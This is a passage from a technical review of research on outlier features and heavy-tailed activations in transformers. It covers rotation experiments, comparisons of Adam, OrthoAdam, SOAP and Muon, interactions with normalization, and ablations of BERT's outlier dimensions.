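Later work supports this result. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, also trained models with a single learned factor, and the kurtosis stayed high even when they removed the bias terms as well. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared several kinds of normalization, including one with no learned factors. Outliers appeared with every kind, and the version without learned factors had the highest kurtosis.

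### Rotating a finished model

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In the 16-bit format fp16, every number between 1,024 and 2,048 has to be a whole number, so adding 0.3 to 2,000 gives 2,000. If a feature of size 2,000 occupies one coordinate, small features lose precision only there. If it is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates, it adds about 56 to each of them. Numbers of that size are 0.03 apart in fp16, compared with 0.001 for numbers just above 1, so every coordinate becomes less precise. Keeping features of different magnitudes in different coordinates might therefore help the network.

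With the new normalization, rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the stream would leave the output unchanged if the arithmetic were exact, so any change in a real model's loss must come from rounding. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a trained model so that its large features no longer lay along the axes. Its test loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation. The rotations tended to increase the loss, but by much less than it varies between models trained from different random starting weights.

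The finished model therefore gains almost nothing from having its large features on single coordinates, and in some number formats this alignment is a disadvantage. *QuaRot* rotates LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters to spread out the large values, which makes the models easier to run with 4-bit integers.

However, rounding could still matter during training. Gradients also span many orders of magnitude, and a test on a finished model doesn't involve them.

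### Training with rotations in place

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations from the start. In one, every read from the stream uses the same rotation, and every write uses its inverse. In the other, every read and every write has its own independent rotation.

They measured kurtosis in the residual stream and again after the rotation, just before a feed-forward layer multiplies the result by its weights. Without built-in rotations, both measurements use the same axes.

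| Model | Performance | Tails in the residual stream | Tails where feed-forward layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with LayerNorm | Baseline | Heavy | Same axes |
| Single-factor normalization | Same | As heavy or slightly heavier | Same axes |
| One shared rotation | Same | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | About as heavy as in the original |
| Independent rotations | Same | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Small, mainly in early layers |

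The rotated models' losses differed slightly from the baseline's early in training. The researchers judged that within about a billion tokens the remaining differences were no larger than noise.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need a privileged basis to train or work well. This is reasonable for the residual stream, but not for every change of coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains networks less well after a rotation of the whole parameter space, which mixes weights from different layers. Rotations within each layer do less damage. The built-in rotations are milder still, because they never mix weights from different matrices.

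### What the shared rotation tests

A short calculation shows why the shared rotation is such a good test of rounding. Let $R$ be the rotation, $N$ the single-factor normalization and $h$ the stream as the model stores it. A feed-forward block changes the stream to

$$h' = h + R^\top W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}} R\,N(h)\big)$$

Now multiply both sides by $R$ and write $g = Rh$ for the stream as the layers receive it. Because $R\,N(h) = N(Rh)$, the result is

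$$g' = g + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}} N(g)\big)$$

This is the formula for an ordinary block. The weights also receive the same gradients as in an ordinary transformer, so even Adam takes the same steps. With exact arithmetic, the model would learn what an ordinary transformer learns from the same starting weights, and the outliers would have to line up with the axes of $g$.

The only difference is where some of the rounding happens. The model adds each block's output to the stream in the coordinates of $h$. If outliers arose because it is better not to add large and small numbers in the same coordinate, they should line up with the axes of $h$. But the kurtosis of $h$ was almost exactly 3, and the heavy tails appeared in $g$. This is strong evidence against the part of Nanda and Silverstein's explanation that concerns additions to the stream.

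The computer also rounds numbers inside the layers, both in each neuron's sum of products of weights and coordinates of $g$ and in the gradients of those weights. The shared rotation doesn't change the axes for either of these steps, so it can't separate the effects of this rounding from Adam's. Elhage and colleagues call their case against numerical precision strong but "not completely airtight".

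They also argue that if alignment had a numerical benefit, forcing the layers to work in many unrelated bases should have hurt performance noticeably. They consider this only moderate evidence, which seems right, because variation between training runs could easily hide the loss of a small benefit.

The number format does affect activations in other ways. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of 6 billion parameters with the same architecture in fp16 and in bf16, another 16-bit format. Rounding the activations of one block to 8-bit integers caused 6.9 times as much error in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model. Compared with fp16, bf16 has three more bits for range and three fewer for precision, so its steps are eight times as wide. If coarse steps encouraged outliers, as Nanda and Silverstein's explanation implies, the bf16 model should have had the larger error.

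Ahmadian and colleagues suspect that the problem is fp16's narrower range, which can turn very small numbers into zero. They measured rounding error and the spread of activations, neither of which shows whether features line up with axes. The format may therefore affect how large activations become without causing features to line up with axes.

### Why the layers need a common basis

When independent rotations make each layer read the stream along its own axes, the heavy tails almost vanish. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer has only a small effect and that most of the alignment arises because all the layers share a basis.

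Suppose each of 24 blocks adds a vector of length 1 to the stream and tends to put it on the first axis of its own basis. If all the blocks share a basis, the contributions add up to 24 on one coordinate. With independent rotations, the 24 vectors point in unrelated directions. On the first axis of any one block's basis, that block contributes 1 and each of the others typically contributes about 0.03, with random signs, so the total is close to 1, an unremarkable value for a coordinate.

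Elhage and colleagues report kurtosis only for the whole stream and for the inputs to feed-forward layers, so in the model with independent rotations, each block's output might still line up with the axes along which that block writes, even though the sum of the outputs doesn't line up with any set of axes. Measuring the kurtosis of each output before its rotation would show whether it does.

The disappearance of the tails also helps identify their cause. A layer that rotates the stream and then multiplies it by $W_{\text{in}}$ computes the same function as an ordinary layer with the matrix $W_{\text{in}}R$. SGD is equivariant under rotation, so with Gaussian starting weights and exact arithmetic, independent rotations would make no systematic difference to a model trained with SGD.

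Rotating the residual stream made a large difference in these experiments, so something in the training must depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. Adam depends on them, but so do non-Gaussian starting weights and rounding in the weights' gradients. The experiments therefore don't show that Adam caused the difference.

### How Adam became the main suspect

Elhage and colleagues tentatively blame Adam because it is the strongest operation they know of that still depends on the axes. They say they haven't proved this and that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved. According to Caples and Neuhaus, Elhage and colleagues suggested training with SGD to isolate Adam's effect but didn't pursue it.

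Elimination can point to the wrong cause if the list of candidates is incomplete, and this list omits dropout. Some models apply dropout to each block's output before adding it to the stream. This sets individual coordinates to zero, which breaks the rotation symmetry just as LayerNorm's factors do.

He and colleagues later trained a model of 125 million parameters with and without dropout. They used a variant of kurtosis that first averages each coordinate's squared activations over tokens, so its lowest possible value is 1. The average over layers was 25.6 with dropout and 46.7 without. Dropout is evidently not necessary for outliers. The 2023 experiments couldn't have shown this because they didn't vary dropout, and they didn't vary the distribution of the initial weights either.

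Testing possible causes one at a time can also mislead when more than one contributes. Suppose LayerNorm's learned factors and Adam could each produce outliers alone. Adam would then still produce them after LayerNorm was replaced, which would explain why they remained. The replacement shows that the learned factors aren't necessary for outliers, but a model trained with them and without Adam might still have some.

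A cause can also be necessary for a pattern but not enough to produce it alone. Every model in the study had some form of normalization. He et al. designed a transformer block without the standard normalization layers. When they trained it with a version of Adam, the outliers were much smaller. They attribute the extreme outliers of language models to an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

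This is consistent with the earlier result. A normalization with a single factor treats all directions alike, so it can't explain why a large feature lies along an axis, but it may still help the feature become large. The evidence Elhage and colleagues use to rule out LayerNorm concerns only its dependence on the axes, which leaves open whether normalization plays a part in producing outliers.

One response to this uncertainty is to change several suspected causes together. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced Adam with Muon, used a normalization with a single scaling factor and added a learned projection to the embeddings. This is sensible if the goal is to prevent outliers, but the combination's success doesn't show which changes were needed.

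### Large features that kurtosis can't see

The model with a shared rotation shows that a stream can have a kurtosis of 3 and still contain very large features. Its stored stream $h$ looks Gaussian but has tails about as heavy as the baseline's after rotation. The features are as large in $h$ as in $g$, but each is spread over many coordinates in $h$.

The low kurtosis of the model with independent rotations is therefore ambiguous. The large features may have shrunk, or they may lie in directions unrelated to the axes that Elhage and colleagues examined. One could check by computing the singular values of a matrix of activations with one row per token, since a rotation doesn't change them. One singular value far larger than the rest would mean that a single direction still dominates the stream.

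The study provides even less evidence about what the large features do. Elhage and colleagues call the preference for the standard basis a side effect of training, which is a claim about where the features lie rather than what they do. *S2D* (2026) cites a result in which rotating the basis removes outliers without loss of performance, and takes it as "confirming they are not functionally necessary". But rotating a feature does not remove it, and the network may still need it.

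*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that outliers control the strength of other features through RMSNorm. A feature of the same length would have this effect in any direction, whether it occupied one coordinate or all 1,280.

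## Changing the optimizer

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but never trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus did, using a language model with 12 million parameters, small enough to train with Adam in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories that even tiny models can learn to imitate.

The excess kurtosis of the residual stream (kurtosis minus 3, so 0 for a Gaussian) rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum. Both models reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

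The unequal training length probably doesn't explain the SGD model's low kurtosis. Adam's outliers grew during training, and the SGD model had far more steps in which to develop its own. If the runs had been equally long, the SGD model would have been much worse, and its low kurtosis might only have shown that it had learned little.

The small scale is a more serious limitation. LLaMA2-7B has over 500 times as many parameters, and high kurtosis in a tiny model may not be the same phenomenon as LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. Caples and Neuhaus also plotted the rise under Adam at only one position in the middle layer, the exclamation mark at the end of a short sentence. A plot of one position can't show whether a coordinate is large at every token or only at a few, and the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B occur at punctuation as well as at the first token.

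Caples and Neuhaus show that replacing Adam with SGD removes the high kurtosis in their model, which nobody could infer from elimination alone. They write that they "conclusively" show Adam to be the cause, but one comparison in one small model can't establish this for transformers in general. Because they changed only the optimizer, they also can't tell whether Adam produces outliers alone or only in combination with another part of the model. Low kurtosis doesn't rule out very large features in the SGD model's stream.

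### Running Adam on rotated axes

Replacing Adam with SGD changes two things at once. The update stops depending on the axes, and the weights stop receiving separately scaled steps. Kaul and colleagues designed an optimizer, OrthoAdam, that keeps the separate scaling but applies it along different axes. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each set of weights and keeps it fixed. Each training step then works as follows:

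1. Compute the gradient $g$ as usual, in the model's own coordinates.
2. Rotate it to get $\bar g = Qg$.
3. Update Adam's running averages of $\bar g$ and of its squared entries, $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\bar g$ and $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\bar g^2$.
4. Correct both averages for starting at zero and compute the step $\bar s = m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$.
5. Rotate the step back, $s = Q^\top \bar s$, and subtract a multiple of it from the weights.

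Only the coordinates in which Adam computes its step are rotated, and the model itself is unchanged. Adam normally moves two weights with steady slopes of 10 and 0.1 by equal amounts. A 45-degree rotation turns the slopes into about 7.0 and 7.1. Adam's step in these coordinates is (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) when rotated back, so the weight with the small slope no longer moves.

For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, $Q$ mixes the coordinates of the stream. This is nearly the same as Elhage and colleagues' experiment with independent rotations, except that the rotations are in the optimizer instead of the model. If we train $QW$ with ordinary Adam and multiply $QW$ by $Q^\top$ whenever the model uses it, the model's weights change exactly as they would under OrthoAdam.

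OrthoAdam is a closer control than SGD because almost everything else can stay the same. Kaul and colleagues trained their SGD models eight times as long as the others, with a peak learning rate 200 times as high. Their OrthoAdam models used the same learning rate and number of steps as their Adam models and learned about as well. The control is still imperfect because mixing the slopes also makes them more alike, as the example shows, so OrthoAdam loses some of Adam's unequal scaling as well as its axes.

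They compared the optimizers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well each model predicts text, and lower is better. The kurtosis figures are raw rather than excess values, so a Gaussian would have a kurtosis of 3.

| Optimizer | Averages past slopes | Scales weights separately | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
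| SGD | No | No | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| Adam | Yes | Yes | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Yes | Yes, on rotated axes | 26.8 | 3.0 |

The first four rows show the effects of Adam's two ingredients, momentum and separate scaling. Momentum alone barely raises the kurtosis, while separate scaling alone raises it to 70.5, and combining them doubles that. SGD with momentum reached the best perplexity of all, so a model of this size can evidently predict text well without outliers, given enough training. Plain SGD is weak evidence for this because it learned so poorly.

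These are single runs, and the SGD rows still differ from the others in training length and learning rate. Adam and OrthoAdam match on both, so comparing them strongly suggests that, in this design, outliers appear because Adam scales weights along the model's own axes.

### The first token and all the others

The design behind these numbers includes two modifications to GPT-2. One is a normalization with a single learned factor. The other is softmax-1, which Kaul and colleagues introduced to get rid of attention sinks:

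$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator of softmax-1 lets a head give every token a weight near zero. If a head gives two tokens scores of −3, ordinary softmax assigns each a weight of 0.5, and softmax-1 assigns each about 0.045. Adding an empty token with a score of zero to ordinary softmax would have the same effect.

In one pair of models, the first token received 46 percent of all attention with ordinary softmax and 4 percent with softmax-1, and the two models predicted equally well. The first token attracts attention because it is the only one visible from every position. When Kaul and colleagues made the first ten tokens visible from every position, one of the ten still dominated, but it was not always the first.

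They then varied the softmax and the optimizer together in models trained longer, and measured kurtosis separately at the first token and at all other tokens.

| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Softmax-1 | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
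| GPT-2, 130M | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Ordinary | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Softmax-1 | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 models, softmax-1 makes the first token's activations resemble those of the other tokens, which it leaves unchanged. OrthoAdam mainly changes the activations of the other tokens. This fits the distinction between massive activations, which seem to depend on attention, and outlier dimensions, which seem to depend on the optimizer.

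The effects aren't independent, however. At the first token, OrthoAdam lowers the kurtosis by only 13 percent under ordinary softmax but by 94 percent under softmax-1. Neither change works well there without the other, even though Kaul and colleagues, who needed both, describe attention sinks and outliers as unrelated phenomena that need separate solutions.

The Llama 2 result is harder to interpret. OrthoAdam seems to have no effect with ordinary softmax, yet combining it with softmax-1 almost eliminates the outliers. With ordinary softmax, the figures for Adam and OrthoAdam are suspiciously close: both kurtosis values agree to within 0.3 percent, and the largest activations to within 1.4 percent. Two models trained with different optimizers would rarely match so well on four measures. OrthoAdam may really have no effect here, or someone may have evaluated a model trained with Adam by mistake.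 Kaul and colleagues reported the same values in their preprint and in the published version, and only a new training run would show which explanation is right.

Their abstract reports that kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1. These values are for the first token in their largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and they compare training with neither change to training with both. At the other tokens, kurtosis fell from 351.9 to 3.0. They didn't train this model with only one of the changes, so we can't tell from this result how much OrthoAdam contributed.

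In the shorter runs used to compare optimizers, OrthoAdam also had a much higher kurtosis with ordinary softmax (323) than with softmax-1 (3.0). Each of these is a single figure for the whole model, with no separate value for the first token. In the longer GPT-2 run, OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax had a kurtosis of 446.4 at the first token and 20.2 elsewhere, so the first token probably accounts for most of the 323.

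The first token's high kurtosis under OrthoAdam is still strange. In a stream with 768 coordinates the maximum is about 768, so a value of 446 means that one or two coordinates dominate the vector. Ordinary softmax can lead a network to make some feature large, but it can't favour one coordinate over another, because attention scores don't change when the stream rotates. Something else in training, perhaps rounding, must have singled out an axis, but Kaul and colleagues don't identify it. Elhage and colleagues saw nothing like this in their model with independent rotations, but they averaged over all positions, and one token with a kurtosis of 446 among 1,024 would raise an average of 3 by only about 0.4.

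### Large vectors with a kurtosis of 3

Kaul and colleagues also recorded the largest activation in each layer, which makes the models with both changes a useful test of what low kurtosis implies. In a Gaussian vector with 1,024 coordinates, the largest value is typically about 3.4 times the standard deviation. The 350-million-parameter model with both changes has 1,024 coordinates and a nearly Gaussian kurtosis of 3.1, and its largest value outside the first token averaged 333. A typical coordinate therefore had a magnitude near 100, and the whole vector had a length of about 3,100.

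In the same model with Adam and ordinary softmax, the largest coordinate averaged 3,801, so the vectors were at least that long. The vectors may therefore have become only moderately shorter, while their length spread from a few coordinates to all of them. The shortening is clearer in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where the same estimate gives a still considerable length of about 1,700, down from at least 7,051 before the changes.

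The two changes removed the vectors' alignment with the axes but did not make the vectors small, which bears on the claim that outliers are artifacts of Adam.

The alignment is the main problem for someone who wants to run a model with low-precision numbers, and removing it helped a lot. When Kaul and colleagues converted the weights and activations of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers using the coarsest method they tried, its perplexity rose from 13.44 to 45.05. With both changes, it rose only from 13.33 to 13.45.

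### Normalization reverses the result

Another set of short runs kept softmax-1 and varied the normalization instead.

| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, single factor | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one factor per coordinate | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |

OrthoAdam eliminates the outliers only in the first row. When the network has one learned factor per coordinate, kurtosis is higher with OrthoAdam than with Adam. These factors break the rotation symmetry, as Adam does, so they are another cause of differences between the axes. Moving Adam's scaling to other axes doesn't remove that cause.

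Elhage and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect because they trained all their models with Adam. Outliers can form without the per-coordinate factors, but these factors can evidently produce outliers when the optimizer doesn't.

Replacing Adam with OrthoAdam lowers the kurtosis by 137 when the normalization has a single factor and raises it by about 150 when it has a factor per coordinate. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one change depends on the setting of another. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, about 287, which is larger than either effect. No single figure can therefore describe how much Adam contributes to outliers, because the amount differs with the normalization and also with the kind of softmax.

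Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the "primary contributor" to outliers. Their table supports this for models that combine single-factor normalization with softmax-1. Most released language models instead use per-coordinate factors and ordinary softmax, and the paper reports no OrthoAdam result for that combination in its short runs. All the SGD models also used single-factor normalization, so these results can't show whether SGD avoids outliers with LayerNorm.

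Their table also lacks repeated runs, so the smaller differences, such as the one between 244.7 and 188.4, are hard to judge. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) used a better design for a related question. It combined three kinds of normalization with two optimizers, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model three times with each combination.

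Abouzeid tested Derf, which replaces normalization with a fixed S-shaped curve that squashes each coordinate. Its loss was 0.31 nats worse than RMSNorm's under AdamW and 0.97 nats worse under Muon, an interaction of 0.66 nats. The interaction for DyT, another squashing function, was −0.10 nats. Abouzeid didn't measure outlier dimensions, but the results confirm that researchers can't assume optimizers and normalization layers act independently.

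### How separate scaling could build an outlier

Kaul and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the matrices that feed-forward blocks use to write to the residual stream. In a 130-million-parameter model trained with Adam, the weights for the outlier coordinates were unusually large, and Adam's running averages of their squared gradients were unusually small. A small average makes Adam's step large relative to the gradient. The researchers suggest that this happens mainly early in training, before the averages have settled. In a model trained with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, the averages were much more uniform.

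The causation could also run the other way, with the outlier appearing first and causing the small averages. When one coordinate dominates a vector, normalization holds its value nearly constant. For example, RMSNorm turns both (100, 1, −1, 1) and (110, 1, −1, 1) into vectors whose first entry is 2.00. Increasing the dominant coordinate by 10 percent therefore has hardly any effect on later layers, and the slopes for the weights that produce it become small.

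Both accounts may be right. Under SGD, a coordinate whose slopes had become small would almost stop growing. Adam compensates for small slopes, so it could keep enlarging the coordinate as long as the slopes kept the same sign. This is speculation, but it would explain why changing either the normalization or the optimizer can shrink the outliers. Recording the averages and the activations throughout training would show which changes first.

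He et al. tested the role of separate scaling with a more gradual intervention. Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator of each step, which limits how much Adam can amplify small slopes. Suppose two weights have steady slopes of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, their steps are 1.00 and 0.99. With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, they are 0.91 and 0.09.

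In 130-million-parameter models, raising $\epsilon$ reduced outliers. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 also reduced them, without slowing learning. These are convincing controls because the optimizer is otherwise unchanged. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10 but made learning much slower.

These figures use He and colleagues' variant of kurtosis, whose minimum is 1, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

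### Changing the block and keeping Adam

At 7 billion parameters, He and colleagues also got peak kurtosis below 10 without changing the optimizer. They used their "Outlier Protected" block, which has no standard normalization layers. To keep training stable, the block scales down what it adds to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. With AdamW, the model with this block had the same loss as a standard one.

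Adam alone therefore doesn't produce extreme outliers in every transformer. The new block differs from a standard one in several ways, so this result doesn't show that normalization is also required. Scaling down the additions to the residual stream also reduced outliers in a model that kept its normalization.

He and colleagues connect these results through an identity about a layer's activations. Write them as a table with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, one per coordinate, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Let $t_a$ be the rows and $c_i$ the columns. Then

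$$n^2 d\,\kappa + \sum_{i\neq j}(c_i\cdot c_j)^2 = \sum_{a,b}(t_a\cdot t_b)^2$$

where $\kappa$ is their variant of kurtosis. The right side is large when the vectors of different tokens point in similar directions. In that case, either some coordinates must be outliers or different coordinates must be strongly correlated.

Suppose two tokens both have the vector $(\sqrt2, 0)$. The kurtosis is 2, the correlation term is 0, and both sides of the identity equal 16. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns both into (1, 1). The kurtosis falls to its minimum of 1, the correlation term rises to 8, and both sides still equal 16.

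A rotation never changes the right side of the identity, because it preserves the dot products between the tokens' vectors. This suggests that the architecture and the task influence how similar those vectors become, while the optimizer's dependence on the axes influences whether the similarity appears as a few huge coordinates or as correlations among many. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the largest outliers also had the most similar tokens. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and its average similarity above 0.8, at about the same point in training. This is a correlation, and we can't tell from the identity alone which drives the other.

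### Letting the gradients choose the axes

OrthoAdam uses random axes. SOAP, another optimizer that He and colleagues tested, calculates its axes from the gradients, applies AdamW along them and rotates the step back. Because these axes rotate with the gradients, SOAP is approximately equivariant, so the symmetry argument predicts fewer outliers.

They trained versions of OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, then converted the weights and activations to 8-bit integers. The models below used the same learning rate and no dropout. The gated block lets each attention head suppress its own output.

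| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis (minimum 1) | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP improved every model's predictions and reduced its outliers. The reduction depended on the block, ranging from a factor of about 12 in the standard model to less than 2 with gated attention. This is more evidence, from a different architecture and optimizer, that the two interact.

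Because kurtosis depends on fourth powers, the drop from 61.4 to 5.1 reflects a smaller proportional change in the size of the coordinates. If a single coordinate were responsible, it would be about 17 times as large as the others at a kurtosis of 61.4 and about 8 times as large at 5.1. Changing the optimizer still had a clear practical benefit, since the standard model became nearly useless at 8 bits with AdamW but not with SOAP.

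This result is in some tension with the OrthoAdam experiments. The standard OPT model has LayerNorm and ordinary softmax, each of which prevented OrthoAdam from eliminating outliers. SOAP may work better because its axes follow the gradients throughout training, while OrthoAdam's are random and fixed. The different definitions of kurtosis could also explain part of the discrepancy. Training the same model with each optimizer and measuring kurtosis under both definitions would separate these explanations.

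### The cost of rotating Adam

Among models with softmax-1, those trained with OrthoAdam have worse perplexity by 0.1 to 0.2 points at every size where Kaul and colleagues made the comparison, a small difference of less than 0.01 nats of loss. They write that OrthoAdam has no performance penalty, but their main comparison is between a model with both OrthoAdam and softmax-1 and a model with neither, and softmax-1 slightly improves perplexity by itself. Using the two together also slowed training of the 130-million-parameter model from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second.

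*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports much larger drops in performance when networks are trained using Adam with rotated gradients. The gradients were rotated in four different ways, while the network stayed in its usual coordinates, as with OrthoAdam.

| Rotation | Weights it mixes | Effect on a 124M GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading into one neuron | No harm, slight improvement |
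| Input-wise | Those leading out of one neuron | Slower training |
| Layer-wise | All weights in a layer | Slower still |
| Global | All weights in the network | 16% slower |

A global rotation slowed the training of a small image transformer by 96 percent but had little effect on a convolutional ResNet-50. In GPT-2, the global rotation also made Adam's averages of squared gradients more uniform, so Adam gives the weights more similar step sizes and loses much of its advantage over SGD.

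*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) compared rotated Adam with AdaSGD, which is equivariant because it uses a single scale for all weights. GPT-2 learned fastest with ordinary Adam, and more slowly with rotated Adam than with AdaSGD. Separate scaling along unsuitable axes can therefore make training slower than a single scale would.

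They attribute this to the curvature of the loss. Their measure adds up the absolute values of all entries in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a loss that curves only along the first of two axes, the Hessian might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{which a 45-degree rotation turns into}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

up to signs. The surface has the same shape, but the sum of absolute values doubles from 2 to 4. Xie and colleagues prove that a simplified Adam without momentum converges faster when a closely related quantity is small, and they found that the sum rises on rotated losses where Adam learns more slowly.

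These findings are consistent with OrthoAdam's small penalty, because the rotations have different scopes. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, OrthoAdam applies an input-wise rotation, mixing the weights leading out of each neuron. It never mixes weights from different layers, so a small penalty is roughly what one would expect.

The slowdowns show that the usual axes help Adam, but results from optimizers with better axes make it less likely that outliers are part of the benefit. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, GPT-2 trained faster than with ordinary Adam when the axes came from a singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, refreshed every 200 steps. SOAP, which works on a similar principle, improved the OPT models and shrank their outliers. A model can evidently benefit from separate scaling without concentrating large features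 on single coordinates.

### Muon and the claim that outliers are optimization artifacts

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim about the origin of outliers. In *S²D*, they describe outliers as artifacts of prolonged training with AdamW. They examined the feed-forward layers of three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each more extensively trained than the one before. The outliers grew from one model to the next, as did the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which limits how much the matrix can lengthen a vector. In the ninth layer, this value was 4.81 in CLIP, 7.59 in SigLIP and 8.19 in SigLIP2.

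The comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer, because the three models also differ in their data and training objectives, and none of them was trained without AdamW. More training also generally improves a model, so growing outliers are equally compatible with outliers doing something useful. The singular values add evidence about size, since they would reveal large amplification even in a model whose outliers weren't aligned with the axes.

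Chavan and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP2 with Muon, and large outliers remained. Adam could still have caused them, because Muon is equivariant, and an equivariant optimizer has no tendency to move an existing feature off its axis. In the discussion of the TinyStories experiment, one participant predicted that features would also stay on their axes if a model started training with Adam and switched to SGD. Fine-tuning therefore can't show whether the outliers would have formed if Muon had trained the model from the beginning.

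Some very large models do train that way. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a version of Muon trained Kimi K2, a language model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. For a matrix of averaged gradients $M$, Muon's step is approximately

$$(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$$

Adam evens out the step sizes of individual weights, whereas this formula evens out the singular values of the whole matrix, whatever the coordinates.

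It is unclear whether Kimi K2 has fewer outlier dimensions than comparable models trained with Adam. Even a measurement would be difficult to interpret, because developers who use Muon usually still use Adam to train the embeddings, which write to the residual stream, and the parameters that aren't matrices. Park and colleagues also made other changes to the models they trained with Muon, so those models can't be used to isolate its effect either.

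Muon also doesn't necessarily keep activations small. In Abouzeid's models with Derf, the feed-forward weights in the last layer grew 2.2 times as large under Muon as under AdamW, and the inputs to the squashing function varied 6.6 times as much. The learning rates differed and only AdamW used weight decay, so Muon itself may not be the cause. But comparing the two optimizers by kurtosis alone would miss such growth if it were spread evenly over the coordinates.

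## Removing outliers from trained language models

Retraining with a different optimizer can show why outliers form, but not whether a trained model uses the ones it has. Researchers investigate this by ablation, overwriting part of the trained network and measuring what changes.

The result of removing an outlier can depend on the value that replaces it. Suppose one coordinate varies between 19 and 21 from token to token. Setting it to its median of 20 removes only these small differences, while setting it to 0 also removes a constant of about 20 that later layers may have learned to rely on. If setting it to 0 ruins the predictions and setting it to 20 is harmless, the network relies on the constant and not the differences.

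The two replacements have nearly the same effect on a massive activation. A coordinate that equals 2,000 at the first token and about 0.2 everywhere else has a median of about 0.2, so either replacement removes the extreme value.

### Two coordinates in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in their early study *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in BERT, a transformer from Google that fills in missing words. They searched LayerNorm's learned scaling factors and biases instead of the activations. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if both its factor and its bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers.

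Two of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381, qualified as outliers. Setting their factors and biases to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, raised the loss on missing words from 2.30 to 4.53. Removing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31, averaged over 1,000 random choices.

Random coordinates match the outliers in number but not in size, so removing them is a much smaller change. For a comparison closer in size, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest LayerNorm biases anywhere in the model, along with the corresponding factors. The loss rose to 3.42, an increase about half as large as the one from removing the outlier dimensions. Removing the same coordinate across layers evidently does additional damage. Some of the 24 biases may belong to the outlier dimensions, in which case size alone explains even less of the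 effect.

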